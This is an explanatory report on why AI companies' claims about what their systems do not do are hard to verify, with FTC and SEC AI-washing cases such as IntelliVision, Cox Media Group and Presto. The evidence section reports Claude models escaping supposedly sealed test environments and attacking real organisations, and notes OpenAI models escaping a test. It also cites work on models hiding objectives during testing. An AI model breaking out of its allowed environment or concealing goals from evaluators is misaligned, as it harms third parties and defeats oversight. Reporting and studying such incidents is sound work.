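# Verifying AI companies' public claims about what their systems do not do

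## What is a negative claim, and why is it hard to check?

A negative claim is a public statement that a company or its AI system does not or cannot do something, or that nobody uses the system for a given purpose. AI companies make such claims in privacy policies, advertisements, safety reports and social media posts. A law firm that pastes a client's contract into a chatbot relies on the company's claims about what it does not do with the text. An investor who has heard that a product runs without hidden human workers also relies on a negative claim.

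A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it behaves. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text or images and adjusts the weights little by little until the model imitates the material well. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a later stage in which the model generates several answers to one prompt, human reviewers rate them, and the ratings guide further adjustments. Whatever goes into training can influence the finished model, but usually not in a form that anyone could look up.

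Outsiders rarely have the weights of the leading commercial models. They use the models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the company's computers and get text back. Neither gives the customer access to the training data or the company's logs. Developers publish system cards, documents that report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but each developer writes its own.

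In an early statement of the problem, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. Their examples of typical developer statements included promises to follow the company's own data protocols and not to sell systems intended to cause harm. They wrote that many such statements were too vague to assess with the little information companies made public. They proposed institutional, software and hardware remedies, such as outside audits, audit trails and secure chips, but conceded that some important claims would still resist verification.

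### Five kinds of claim

Negative claims about AI fall roughly into five kinds, according to what the company denies.

- Data: the company denies training on certain data, keeping it or sharing it. "We do not train our models on your data by default," OpenAI told its business customers on a page dated January 8, 2026.
- Output: the system does not produce a certain thing. On January 14, 2026, according to Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026), Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." This is narrower than it sounds, since it concerns nudity, minors and Musk's own knowledge. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported a week later that Grok had made and publicly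 shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. That figure does not contradict Musk's sentence. It lies outside it.
- Capability: the system cannot do a certain thing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, is an account of how three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks. The denial therefore covers the product with its filters on; the bare models plainly had the ability.
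- Process: the company denies that humans take part in some step, or that a test had contact with the outside world. "By default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations" is a sentence from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since June 9, 2026. Approved reviewers can read a conversation once an automated system flags it.
- Use: nobody applies the system to a certain purpose. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, the FTC, recall a photo-app developer that claimed not to run facial recognition on customers' images unless they switched the feature on. According to the agency, that was true only for customers in some jurisdictions. The FTC finalised a settlement with the developer in May 2021.

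These kinds of claims overlap (a promise that no human reads a chat is about both data and process), but each needs different evidence. Training records can help check a claim about data, and tests can help check a claim about capability, while a claim about use may depend on what thousands of customers do with the product.

### What "we do not train on your data" covers

The scope of a claim is the products, customers, dates and actions it covers, given any exceptions in its wording. Scope can matter a great deal, as in the most common data claim, "we do not train on your data".

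The first difficulty is the word "your", which may cover only some of a company's users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on March 13, 2026, the company may train on the conversations of individual ChatGPT users unless they opt out, but by default does not train on what business and API customers send. GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, has a similar policy. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it trains on data from its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from April 24 unless the user opts out, but does not train on data from the Business and Enterprise plans. The same person can easily use both kinds of account, and an employee who opens the personal one by mistake is not covered by the promise made to business customers. The Stack quoted a description of "a huge amount of inadvertent personal account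 use" at organisations that hold enterprise licences.

The word "data" can be just as hard to interpret. GitHub excludes the content of private repositories (stores of code closed to the public) "at rest" from training, and explains that it chose the words "at rest" deliberately. While a programmer works on private code with Copilot, the service processes that code, and on an individual plan GitHub may train on the interaction unless the programmer has opted out. A reader who overlooked "at rest" would wrongly conclude that the same code could not be used for training.

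If someone who has opted out of training at OpenAI presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* contains the same exception for commercial customers, and the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years. Administrators of its Team and Enterprise plans can disable the button, which seems wise if employees discuss confidential files with the model.

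A promise not to train "our models" on users' chats is ambiguous about which models it covers. AI companies run safety classifiers, separate models that scan conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic's consumer policy, *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), lets the company use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, even if the user has not agreed to help improve Claude. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) had described flagged chats as improving abuse detection, "though not the models themselves". Since classifiers are also models, the promise is true only if "our models" means Claude rather than everything the company trains.

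The word "we" in a company's claim can also be unclear, because many customers reach a model through a subcontractor or reseller with its own terms. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud provider, not Anthropic, as the data processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and refers customers to Amazon's documentation. In that documentation, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires anyone who wants Claude Fable 5 to accept a setting called "provider data share", while Anthropic writes that the retained data stays within AWS. The two statements may well be compatible, but a customer has to find and read both to learn who holds which data. GitHub may share Copilot data with affiliates, including its parent Microsoft, but rules out sharing it with outside AI model providers.

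Claims about derived data are even harder to check, because the data may contain none of the customer's words. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published in September 2026, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata (data about how customers use a service) from corporate clients whose content they do not train on. Anthropic says that it aggregates and anonymises this information and does not train on it. The FTC staff point out that a provider could infer a client's size and growth from its API traffic alone. The problem is more acute with synthetic data, which is text that one model writes so that another can learn from it. Suppose a developer had a model write practice problems based on customers' conversations and trained the next model only on those problems. A promise not to train on customers' data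 does not make clear whether this is ruled out. The FTC staff seem inclined to think it is, since they warn against breaking such promises "directly or through workarounds".

Finally, whether a negative claim is true can depend on the date, because companies change their policies. On an older help page, Anthropic promised not to train on users' inputs or outputs unless a safety system flagged them, the user reported them or the user opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated August 28, replaced this promise with a choice about training that every consumer had to make to keep using Claude after October 8. If a user allows training, the company keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms cover "new or resumed" chats, so they apply to a conversation begun under the old promise once the user resumes it. Promises not to keep data change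 too. In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models; by November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it was offering some eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention.

A testable version of the claim would be much longer. It would name the plan, the channel and the period, state whether "model" includes classifiers and whether "data" includes anything derived from the content, and list the exceptions. The short version isn't necessarily dishonest, but because it omits these details, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is true.

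### The asymmetry of evidence

Once the scope is fixed, a negative claim has the form "for everything in this set, X did not happen". A single counterexample refutes it, but confirming it requires checking every input, every running copy of the system and every date in the set.

Checking a negative claim can mean searching a large number of records for a few exceptions, as Anthropic did in 2026. The company regularly tests whether its models can break into computers, and in some of these tests it had told the models that they had no internet access. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found six, across three separate incidents, in which Claude had reached the internet and attacked real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known that the connection was open.

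Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding even one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. This assumes that the inspector has the right set of records, which Anthropic itself did not. Anthropic later reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and that these included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The claim that there were only four incidents is now far better supported than the earlier claim that there were only three, but it still depends on the filter and on Claude's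 reading.

A negative claim can be proved when it concerns a small, closed set that can be searched completely. For example, anyone with a complete list of training files can establish that a certain file is not on it. Proof is harder when the set is open-ended, such as everything users might ever type, or when the claim concerns a property that a system could conceal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that good test results, however many, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on a specific capability.

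A confirmed negative claim can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

Some counterexamples are also easier to see than others. Journalists could estimate the number of Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly on the social network X, but nobody outside a company sees a customer's file enter a training run. Even a break-in can go unnoticed. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had attacked, the first two it reached did not know about the attacks. The company making a claim holds most of the records that could refute it, and usually decides who else may see them. Brundage and colleagues found in 2026 that most outside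 assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

How worrying this is depends partly on whether developers have a motive to mislead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only in-house if no outsider can check. But it considers the incentive to mislead weak, because a California law, SB 53, makes developers publish how they assess and limit such risks, and that record could embarrass them later. This is reasonable, but the record deters only if the contrary facts have some chance of coming out. For training data, that chance is poor. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), government agencies have few if any AI experts, the work of checking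 a disclosure may fall on the people who want to sue, and even establishing that one particular source was in a huge dataset can be difficult.

### Truth, evidence and checkability

People arguing about negative claims often treat three questions as one: whether the claim is true, whether the company had evidence for it when it spoke, and whether an outsider can check it. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

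Anthropic wrongly believed that its tests were sealed off. It also had weak grounds for that belief. By its own account, carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A company can also lack evidence for a claim that may be partly true. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. American law treats whether a company has evidence as a separate question from whether its claim is true, since advertisers must have support for an objective claim before they make it.

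OpenAI's promise to business customers may be an example of the opposite situation. The company can check the promise against its own training records, but a customer with access only to the interface has no comparable way to verify it. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when independent parties cannot reproducibly check it, or when the evidence does not support the conclusion, and they stress that a fragile claim may still be true. Calling such a claim a lie would be a mistake, as would taking the absence of a known counterexample as confirmation. Some corporate customers in the Tom's Hardware report have demanded further assurances about how the two companies handle their data, and others have limited which models their employees may use and for which tasks, though they have not shown that either company broke its word.

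## What evidence does the FTC demand for claims about AI?

The FTC can act against a company that lacked good evidence for an advertising claim, even if nobody can show that the claim is false. This is useful for claims about what a system does not do. An outsider can rarely prove that a company trained on a customer's files, but the agency can demand whatever evidence the company had when it promised not to. The rule comes from a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment.

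### The test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) said that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material. Material means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC has to show only that a claim is likely to mislead people, not that it actually misled anyone. It also usually presumes, without needing proof, that an explicit claim mattered to customers, reasoning that businesses advertise what they think customers care about.

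If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A seller isn't responsible for every foolish reading, and the FTC's example was a shopper who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company might promise "we do not train our models on your data" but train its safety classifiers on customers' chats. If customers reasonably took "our models" to include those classifiers, the company could be liable, whatever it had meant by the phrase. An exception on a help page might protect the company, but only if it was clear and easy to find.

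The FTC added that it would look closely before bringing a case over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie about it. A promise about training data is much harder to judge, because someone can use a chatbot every day for years without learning whether the company kept it.

### How substantiation shifts the burden

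An advertiser must have evidence, called substantiation, before it makes an objective claim. The FTC established this requirement in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, which concerned Pfizer's television commercials claiming that a product called Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, the company had tested the product's safety on animals and people, but before the campaign it had not tested whether the product relieved pain in people. It had injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs, which is weak evidence that rubbing it on human skin numbs the nerves underneath.

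The FTC ruled that a company breaks the law if it makes a claim without a reasonable basis, whether or not the claim is true, but it did not insist on controlled scientific trials. If an untested product turns out not to work, buyers who relied on the advertisement have lost money, and honest competitors may have lost the sale. The FTC thought the manufacturer should bear that risk by checking its claims before making them.

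In *Pfizer*, the FTC treated an unsupported claim as unfair. Its later policy statement on substantiation (FTC, 1984) explained why such a claim is also deceptive. A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. Suppose a company advertises that its software never stores recordings. Customers will assume that somebody has checked. If nobody has, the company has misled them about that, even if the software stores no recordings.

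This makes the agency's task much easier. It has to show that the company made an objective claim, explicitly or by implication, without adequate support at the time. It doesn't have to prove that the claim was false. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the *Pfizer* opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, later wrote that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way". Strictly speaking, the FTC must still prove a violation, but the company has to produce its evidence and can lose if it has none.

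The amount of evidence the FTC requires depends on the claim. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. If an ad doesn't indicate a particular level of support, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. Under these factors, a promise that a chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose of medicine would need far stronger support than a promise that it never uses slang.

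*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* raises two objections to this approach. The first is that an advertiser could weigh every factor conscientiously and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. The second is that Congress expected an advertisement's legality to depend on its truth. In a 1936 debate, a sponsor of the relevant law said the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed its rayon was the best in the world. The second objection has not prevailed. The FTC attached its 1984 statement to a decision that a federal appeals court upheld two years later. The first objection still seems right, and it is a problem for AI companies because experts often disagree about how much testing would show that a model doesn't do something.

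A company that makes a claim without adequate evidence violates the law even if it gathers that evidence later. The FTC may consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, how to judge the earlier evidence, or how broad an order to impose. It also accepts that suing over a claim that has turned out to be true is often inappropriate.

The FTC asks companies privately for evidence to support their claims, through an informal letter or a civil investigative demand (a formal order to supply information). It rarely makes these investigations public before they end. So a company might convince the FTC that it doesn't train on customers' data without those customers ever seeing the evidence.

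### A model in the rules for "free of" claims

The FTC has written detailed guidance on negative claims in environmental marketing. Under its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, a company must not misrepresent that a product is free of a substance. Even a true claim of this kind can be deceptive if the product contains something else that poses the same or a similar risk, or if nobody associates the substance with that type of product.

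In one of the FTC's examples, a T-shirt maker advertises a "chlorine-free bleaching process" that still releases a significant amount of the same harmful byproducts as chlorine bleaching. The claim misleads people who chose the shirt to avoid those byproducts. An AI developer could mislead customers in a similar way if it said it didn't train on their conversations but trained on synthetic data based on them. The model might still learn the confidential details that customers wanted to keep out of it. A company could also mislead people by truthfully advertising that its text-only translation tool doesn't scan users' faces, since this might wrongly suggest that competing tools do.

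The Green Guides also cover small exceptions, which companies usually ignore when they make absolute claims about AI. A company may call a product free of a substance despite a trace of it if the amount is no more than an acknowledged background level, it does not cause the material harm that consumers associate with the substance, and the company did not add it intentionally. The FTC's example is insulation that emits a little formaldehyde, as virtually all indoor environments do.

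For training data, the condition about harm would probably be the hardest to meet. If a few customers had posted their own documents on public websites, and a developer collected them along with everything else, this would resemble background formaldehyde. A confidential contract that entered the training set through a software fault would be different. The company wouldn't have added it intentionally, but even as one file among billions it could do exactly the harm the customer feared, because information doesn't become harmless when diluted, as formaldehyde does.

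The FTC says a company that uses a third-party seal still needs substantiation for the claims the seal conveys. In one of its examples, an outside body certifies a product as "non-toxic" under standards that industry members can veto. The FTC considers the claim deceptive because the seal suggests independence that the certifier lacks.

The Green Guides cover only environmental claims and do not bind the public or the FTC, which must still prove deception in each case. But they show that the agency can make a claim that a product contains none of a substance testable, by specifying what counts as a substitute and how much of the substance is too much.

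### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

The clearest FTC case about a claim that an AI system does not do something concerned IntelliVision, a San Jose, California, company that sells facial recognition software. Its parent company used the software in a home security system and a smart-home panel, where people register their faces and later scan them to get access. An error can lock out a resident or let in a stranger.

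The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, quoted claims that IntelliVision made on its website between late 2018 and early 2024. One was "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". Another was that the software's anti-spoofing technology, meant to tell a live face from a picture, "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". IntelliVision also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

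The FTC had different evidence on each point. For accuracy and bias, it could use test results that were already public while IntelliVision was advertising "zero" bias. The company had submitted its algorithms for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that measures how facial recognition performs for different groups of people. The error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 19, 2023, IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best when ranked by how often they failed to match two pictures of the same person.

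Outsiders could not inspect the data behind the training claim. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people, not millions, and had then used software to create variants of the same faces. This is a common way to get more training material, and it might well have produced millions of images, but the FTC was counting people. That seems the right count for a claim about bias, because a thousand altered pictures of one man don't show how the software treats anyone else.

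The FTC alleged that the company's testing was insufficient to support the unqualified "cannot" in its anti-spoofing claim, and that the company had not checked how the technology performed across demographic groups. It did not describe any photograph that had fooled the system. Without a substantiation requirement, someone would have had to find such a photograph to challenge the claim.

The FTC's charges reflect these differences. It alleged that the claims about market-leading accuracy and millions of faces were false or misleading, but that the claims about bias and spoofing were "false or misleading, or were not substantiated" when IntelliVision made them. With the second wording, the agency could win without proving that the software was biased.

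The FTC did not have to define bias in its case against IntelliVision. In the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next year, wrote that unequal error rates were not necessarily the only or best definition. Others might define bias by the developer's intentions, or by how carefully it had tried to avoid disparities. But because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, it had to substantiate every reasonable one, including equal error rates. The same reasoning should apply to "we do not use your data" or "no human is involved". A vague denial is harder to support than a precise one, so a company that can't support every reasonable reading should specify which one it means.

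IntelliVision settled with the FTC through a consent order, which binds a company's future conduct, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. The commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the proposed order, announced in December 2024, and 5–0 to approve the final version in January 2025. The order bans the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect spoofing. It also bans any claim about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless the company "possesses and relies upon competent and reliable testing" that supports the claim when the company makes it. The announced terms did not include a payment, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $51,744.

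### Operation AI Comply and later cases

IntelliVision was one of a growing number of cases about AI washing (false or unsupported claims about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do). The FTC had begun a coordinated campaign, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024. One target was DoNotPay. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the company had promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional.

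The FTC continued to pursue these cases after the administration changed in January 2025. The table lists four outcomes from the following year, as described in Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026).

| Company | Its claim | The FTC's case | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
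| accessiBe | Its AI tools could make a website meet accessibility guidelines | The company misrepresented what the tools could do | $1 million settlement, April 2025 | Skadden |
| Workado | Its product could accurately detect AI-written text | The company advertised a false level of accuracy | Order requiring evidence for its claims, August 2025; no payment | Skadden |
| Click Profit | It used advanced AI | The claim was false, and the company used other deceptive practices | Judgments of over $20 million against it and its co-defendants, August 2025 | Skadden |
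| Growth Cave | Its software would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course | Users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages themselves | Proposed orders against false claims that AI will improve profits or efficiency, January 2026 | DLA Piper |

Another case, against Air AI, was still pending in February 2026. Growth Cave's claim comes closest to a negative one, since "nearly 100%" automation implies that the customer won't have much to do. It was also easy to check, because customers who had to type in the messages by hand knew that the software wasn't doing it. Customers could not have learned what IntelliVision had trained on just by using its software.

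By DLA Piper's count in May 2026, seven of the last eight cases involved claims that one business made to another. The FTC evidently does not consider corporate customers too sophisticated to need protection. This is encouraging for negative claims, because AI companies make some of their firmest promises about data to those customers.

### Cox Media Group's claim to be listening

According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleged that CMG Media Corporation, known as Cox Media Group, and two smaller marketing firms sold small businesses an AI service called "Active Listening". The firms allegedly told customers that the service detected relevant conversations through smart devices, that they used the voice data to aim advertisements at people in a chosen area, and that those people had opted in. Technology companies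 usually deny the long-held suspicion that phones listen to people in order to choose advertisements.

The FTC alleged that the firms had no such tool, collected no voice data and obtained no consent. It said they bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Under settlements announced on May 21, 2026, the three companies were to pay a total of $930,000, which the FTC intended to use to compensate CMG's customers. The proposed orders also prohibit misrepresentations about collecting voice data and about consent.

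Investigators could establish that a company was not listening by searching for evidence inside the company. A real listening service would require software, contracts with the makers of devices or apps, stored audio, bills for processing it and records of consent, all of which the FTC can demand. If none of these exists, and the invoices show purchases of email lists, then the lists account for the whole product. Examining phones could not have settled the question, because finding no recording on some phones would not rule out a recording on another.

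The FTC may have good grounds for its negative finding about CMG, and it also helps that CMG had claimed to listen. A company accused of inventing a listening tool has every reason to produce the tool, so its failure to do so is strong evidence that the tool doesn't exist. The same method would work much less well on a company that says it never listens, because that company would have reason to withhold any recordings, and its failure to produce them would prove very little. The case also doesn't show that no other company listens.

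### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC took the unusual step of cancelling an order from Operation AI Comply. The order was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the agency had alleged that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed. Users could post thousands of them. The FTC charged Rytr with an unfair practice and with giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering any service that generated reviews.

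The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the FTC set the Rytr order aside without waiting for a request, which Skadden believes it had done only once or twice in two decades. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. Quoting Ferguson's dissent from the original order, it objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

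The decision leaves the law on false claims largely unchanged. The case against Rytr was about what users might do with its product, while the cases against IntelliVision and CMG were about what the companies had said about theirs. The FTC said in the same order that it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do. It also still accepts that a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception, for instance by giving sellers misleading marketing material. It brought that charge against CMG's two smaller partners five months later.

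The Rytr case shows, however, that consent orders are less permanent than they look. IntelliVision's duty to test before making claims about bias lasts only as long as the FTC is willing to maintain and enforce it.

### Is accuracy an implied promise?

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that could greatly increase the number of negative claims about AI, because it would treat the ordinary marketing of a chatbot as making one. Under the proposal, a company would be potentially deceptive if it distorted its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how federal law applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

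The law firm Steptoe lays out the argument that AI companies, by marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, represent explicitly or implicitly that the systems give the best answers reasonably achievable with the technology. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A developer defeats that expectation if it secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal, such as correcting what it regards as historical injustices in the facts. Under this argument, every company that sells a helpful chatbot would in effect be promising that it doesn't secretly steer the answers.

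According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, do not by themselves raise a problem under Section 5, although a company could still mislead people about how often they occur. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its model's other aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent, not "buried in terms of service". Obeying a state law would not excuse deception. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it fears will push developers to alter answers to avoid discriminatory outcomes. It suggests that federal law overrides such state laws where they would require deception.

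Critics attack both the factual premise and the legal theory. In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller complains that the FTC did not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Fentonmiller also argues that "steering" is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the First Amendment protects when social media platforms do it. The FTC set a loose precedent in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news itself. Fentonmiller's most awkward example is Truthly, a chatbot whose maker declares its Catholic outlook and also advertises that it "tells you the truth". The maker has made the disclosure that the FTC wants, but customers might still find the two messages hard to reconcile.

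Arnold & Porter expect companies to object that words like "accuracy" and "objectivity" are too vague to enforce, particularly for general-purpose systems that must also balance helpfulness and safety. The FTC would likely reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. That is a good answer if a company advertised its chatbot as neutral and secretly trained it not to be, but a much weaker one if the company's only "statement" was selling the chatbot as useful.

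The FTC's older doctrine requires advertisers to substantiate implied claims as well as explicit ones. If the FTC combines this proposal with that doctrine, a developer might need evidence, before selling its model, that nothing in training had pushed the answers towards an undisclosed goal. Such a broad negative would be hard to support, because every developer makes thousands of choices about which answers to reward, and it isn't obvious which of them a reasonable user would regard as steering.

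The public could comment on the proposed statement until July 31. It was still a proposal on August 3, when *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urged the agency to withdraw it. The article, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". It is unclear whether the FTC has since adopted the statement.

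### What the cases leave open

None of the companies in these cases develops a leading AI model. Most sold fairly ordinary products or business schemes with exaggerated claims, and the FTC could often refute the claims by examining the product. It has not yet had to show in such a case what happened when a leading model was trained.

Most of the cases also ended in settlements. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and if the company settles, no judge decides whether the allegations are true or the evidence was adequate. The consequences can also be mild. DLA Piper notes that if CMG had refused to settle, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then bring a second one in federal court to get money for customers.

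The advertising industry's self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division (NAD) of the non-profit BBB National Programs, also reviews national advertising for truthfulness. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the NAD has criticised companies for advertising AI features before release, staging demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and basing productivity claims on users' impressions. Its decisions are public but not legally binding, and the FTC does not have to follow them.

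Few of these cases concern negative claims, which is their biggest gap for this report. The best examples are IntelliVision's claims of "zero bias" and "cannot be fooled". The FTC has pursued promises about personal data separately, as in its case against the dating service OkCupid. Texas acted against the medical AI company Pieces over claims about its error rate, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has acted on behalf of investors. In the cases here, the FTC established that a company needs competent testing before it denies that its software is biased. It did not have to decide what evidence would be enough to support "we do not train on your data", which would require a complete record of what went into the model.

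## When does a false claim about AI become securities fraud?

A false claim about AI can become securities fraud if it misleads people about an investment. Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can sue over it, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Two of the best-documented cases concern claims that a product needed no human labour. One product was a drive-through ordering system, and the other was a shopping app.

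### Two rules against misleading investors

Investment advisers, who manage or recommend investments for clients, face the stricter rule. Rule 206(4)-1, known as the Marketing Rule, bars them from advertising an untrue statement of material fact. It also bars them from advertising any material fact unless they reasonably believe they could substantiate it if the SEC asked, which closely resembles the FTC's requirement. The SEC has to prove only negligence, not intent to mislead.

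Rule 10b-5, the general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities, applies to everyone, including private start-ups raising money. It covers untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The speaker must also have intended to deceive or been reckless, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger of misleading people. Anthropic, for example, honestly but wrongly believed that its cybersecurity tests had no internet access. If a developer with that belief told investors the same thing, the statement would be false but probably not fraud under this rule.

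The accuser has to prove all of this. The SEC must show that its case is more likely than not true, and prosecutors must prove theirs beyond reasonable doubt. Private investors must also show that they relied on the claim and lost money because of it. At the start of the lawsuit, they have to set out facts that strongly suggest intent, usually before they can demand the company's documents. This is a serious obstacle if the claim is about what happens inside the company, because the best evidence of intent is in those documents. Investors often have to wait for evidence from a news report, a former employee or a government investigation.

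The SEC has an easier alternative in Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers misleading statements used to obtain money in a sale of securities and where proving negligence is also enough.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

The SEC's first cases over AI washing were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) announced in March of that year that both had told clients they used AI in ways they did not. Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", partly by learning from clients' data. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Neither adviser admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

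Delphia's problem came to light through an SEC examination. According to the agency's order, the firm told examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in its investing, but it went on advertising that it did. The SEC can routinely examine a registered adviser's records without first suspecting wrongdoing, but it has no such power over a company merely because the company develops AI.

### Presto's missing order takers

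Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. The system then read a confirmation aloud, so the customer would have heard only a machine.

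Presto also told investors that 95% to 99% of orders at its largest customer were completed automatically. It was counting orders that restaurant staff hadn't touched and ignoring the workers abroad. That customer's units didn't even run on Presto's own technology, but on that of a supplier, Hi Auto, which had provided the figures. The SEC's findings contain several rates that are easy to confuse:

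| Rate | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 95% to 99% | Orders completed without restaurant staff at the largest customer, using Hi Auto's technology |
| 85% | Average share completed without restaurant staff where Presto used its own technology, as disclosed in December 2023 |
| About 30% | Orders that a newer version completed without a remote worker, at a few pilot sites from June to December 2023 |
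| 0% | Orders that the original version completed without a remote worker |

Presto's executives knew about the problem. One warned colleagues in October 2022 not to use the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work".

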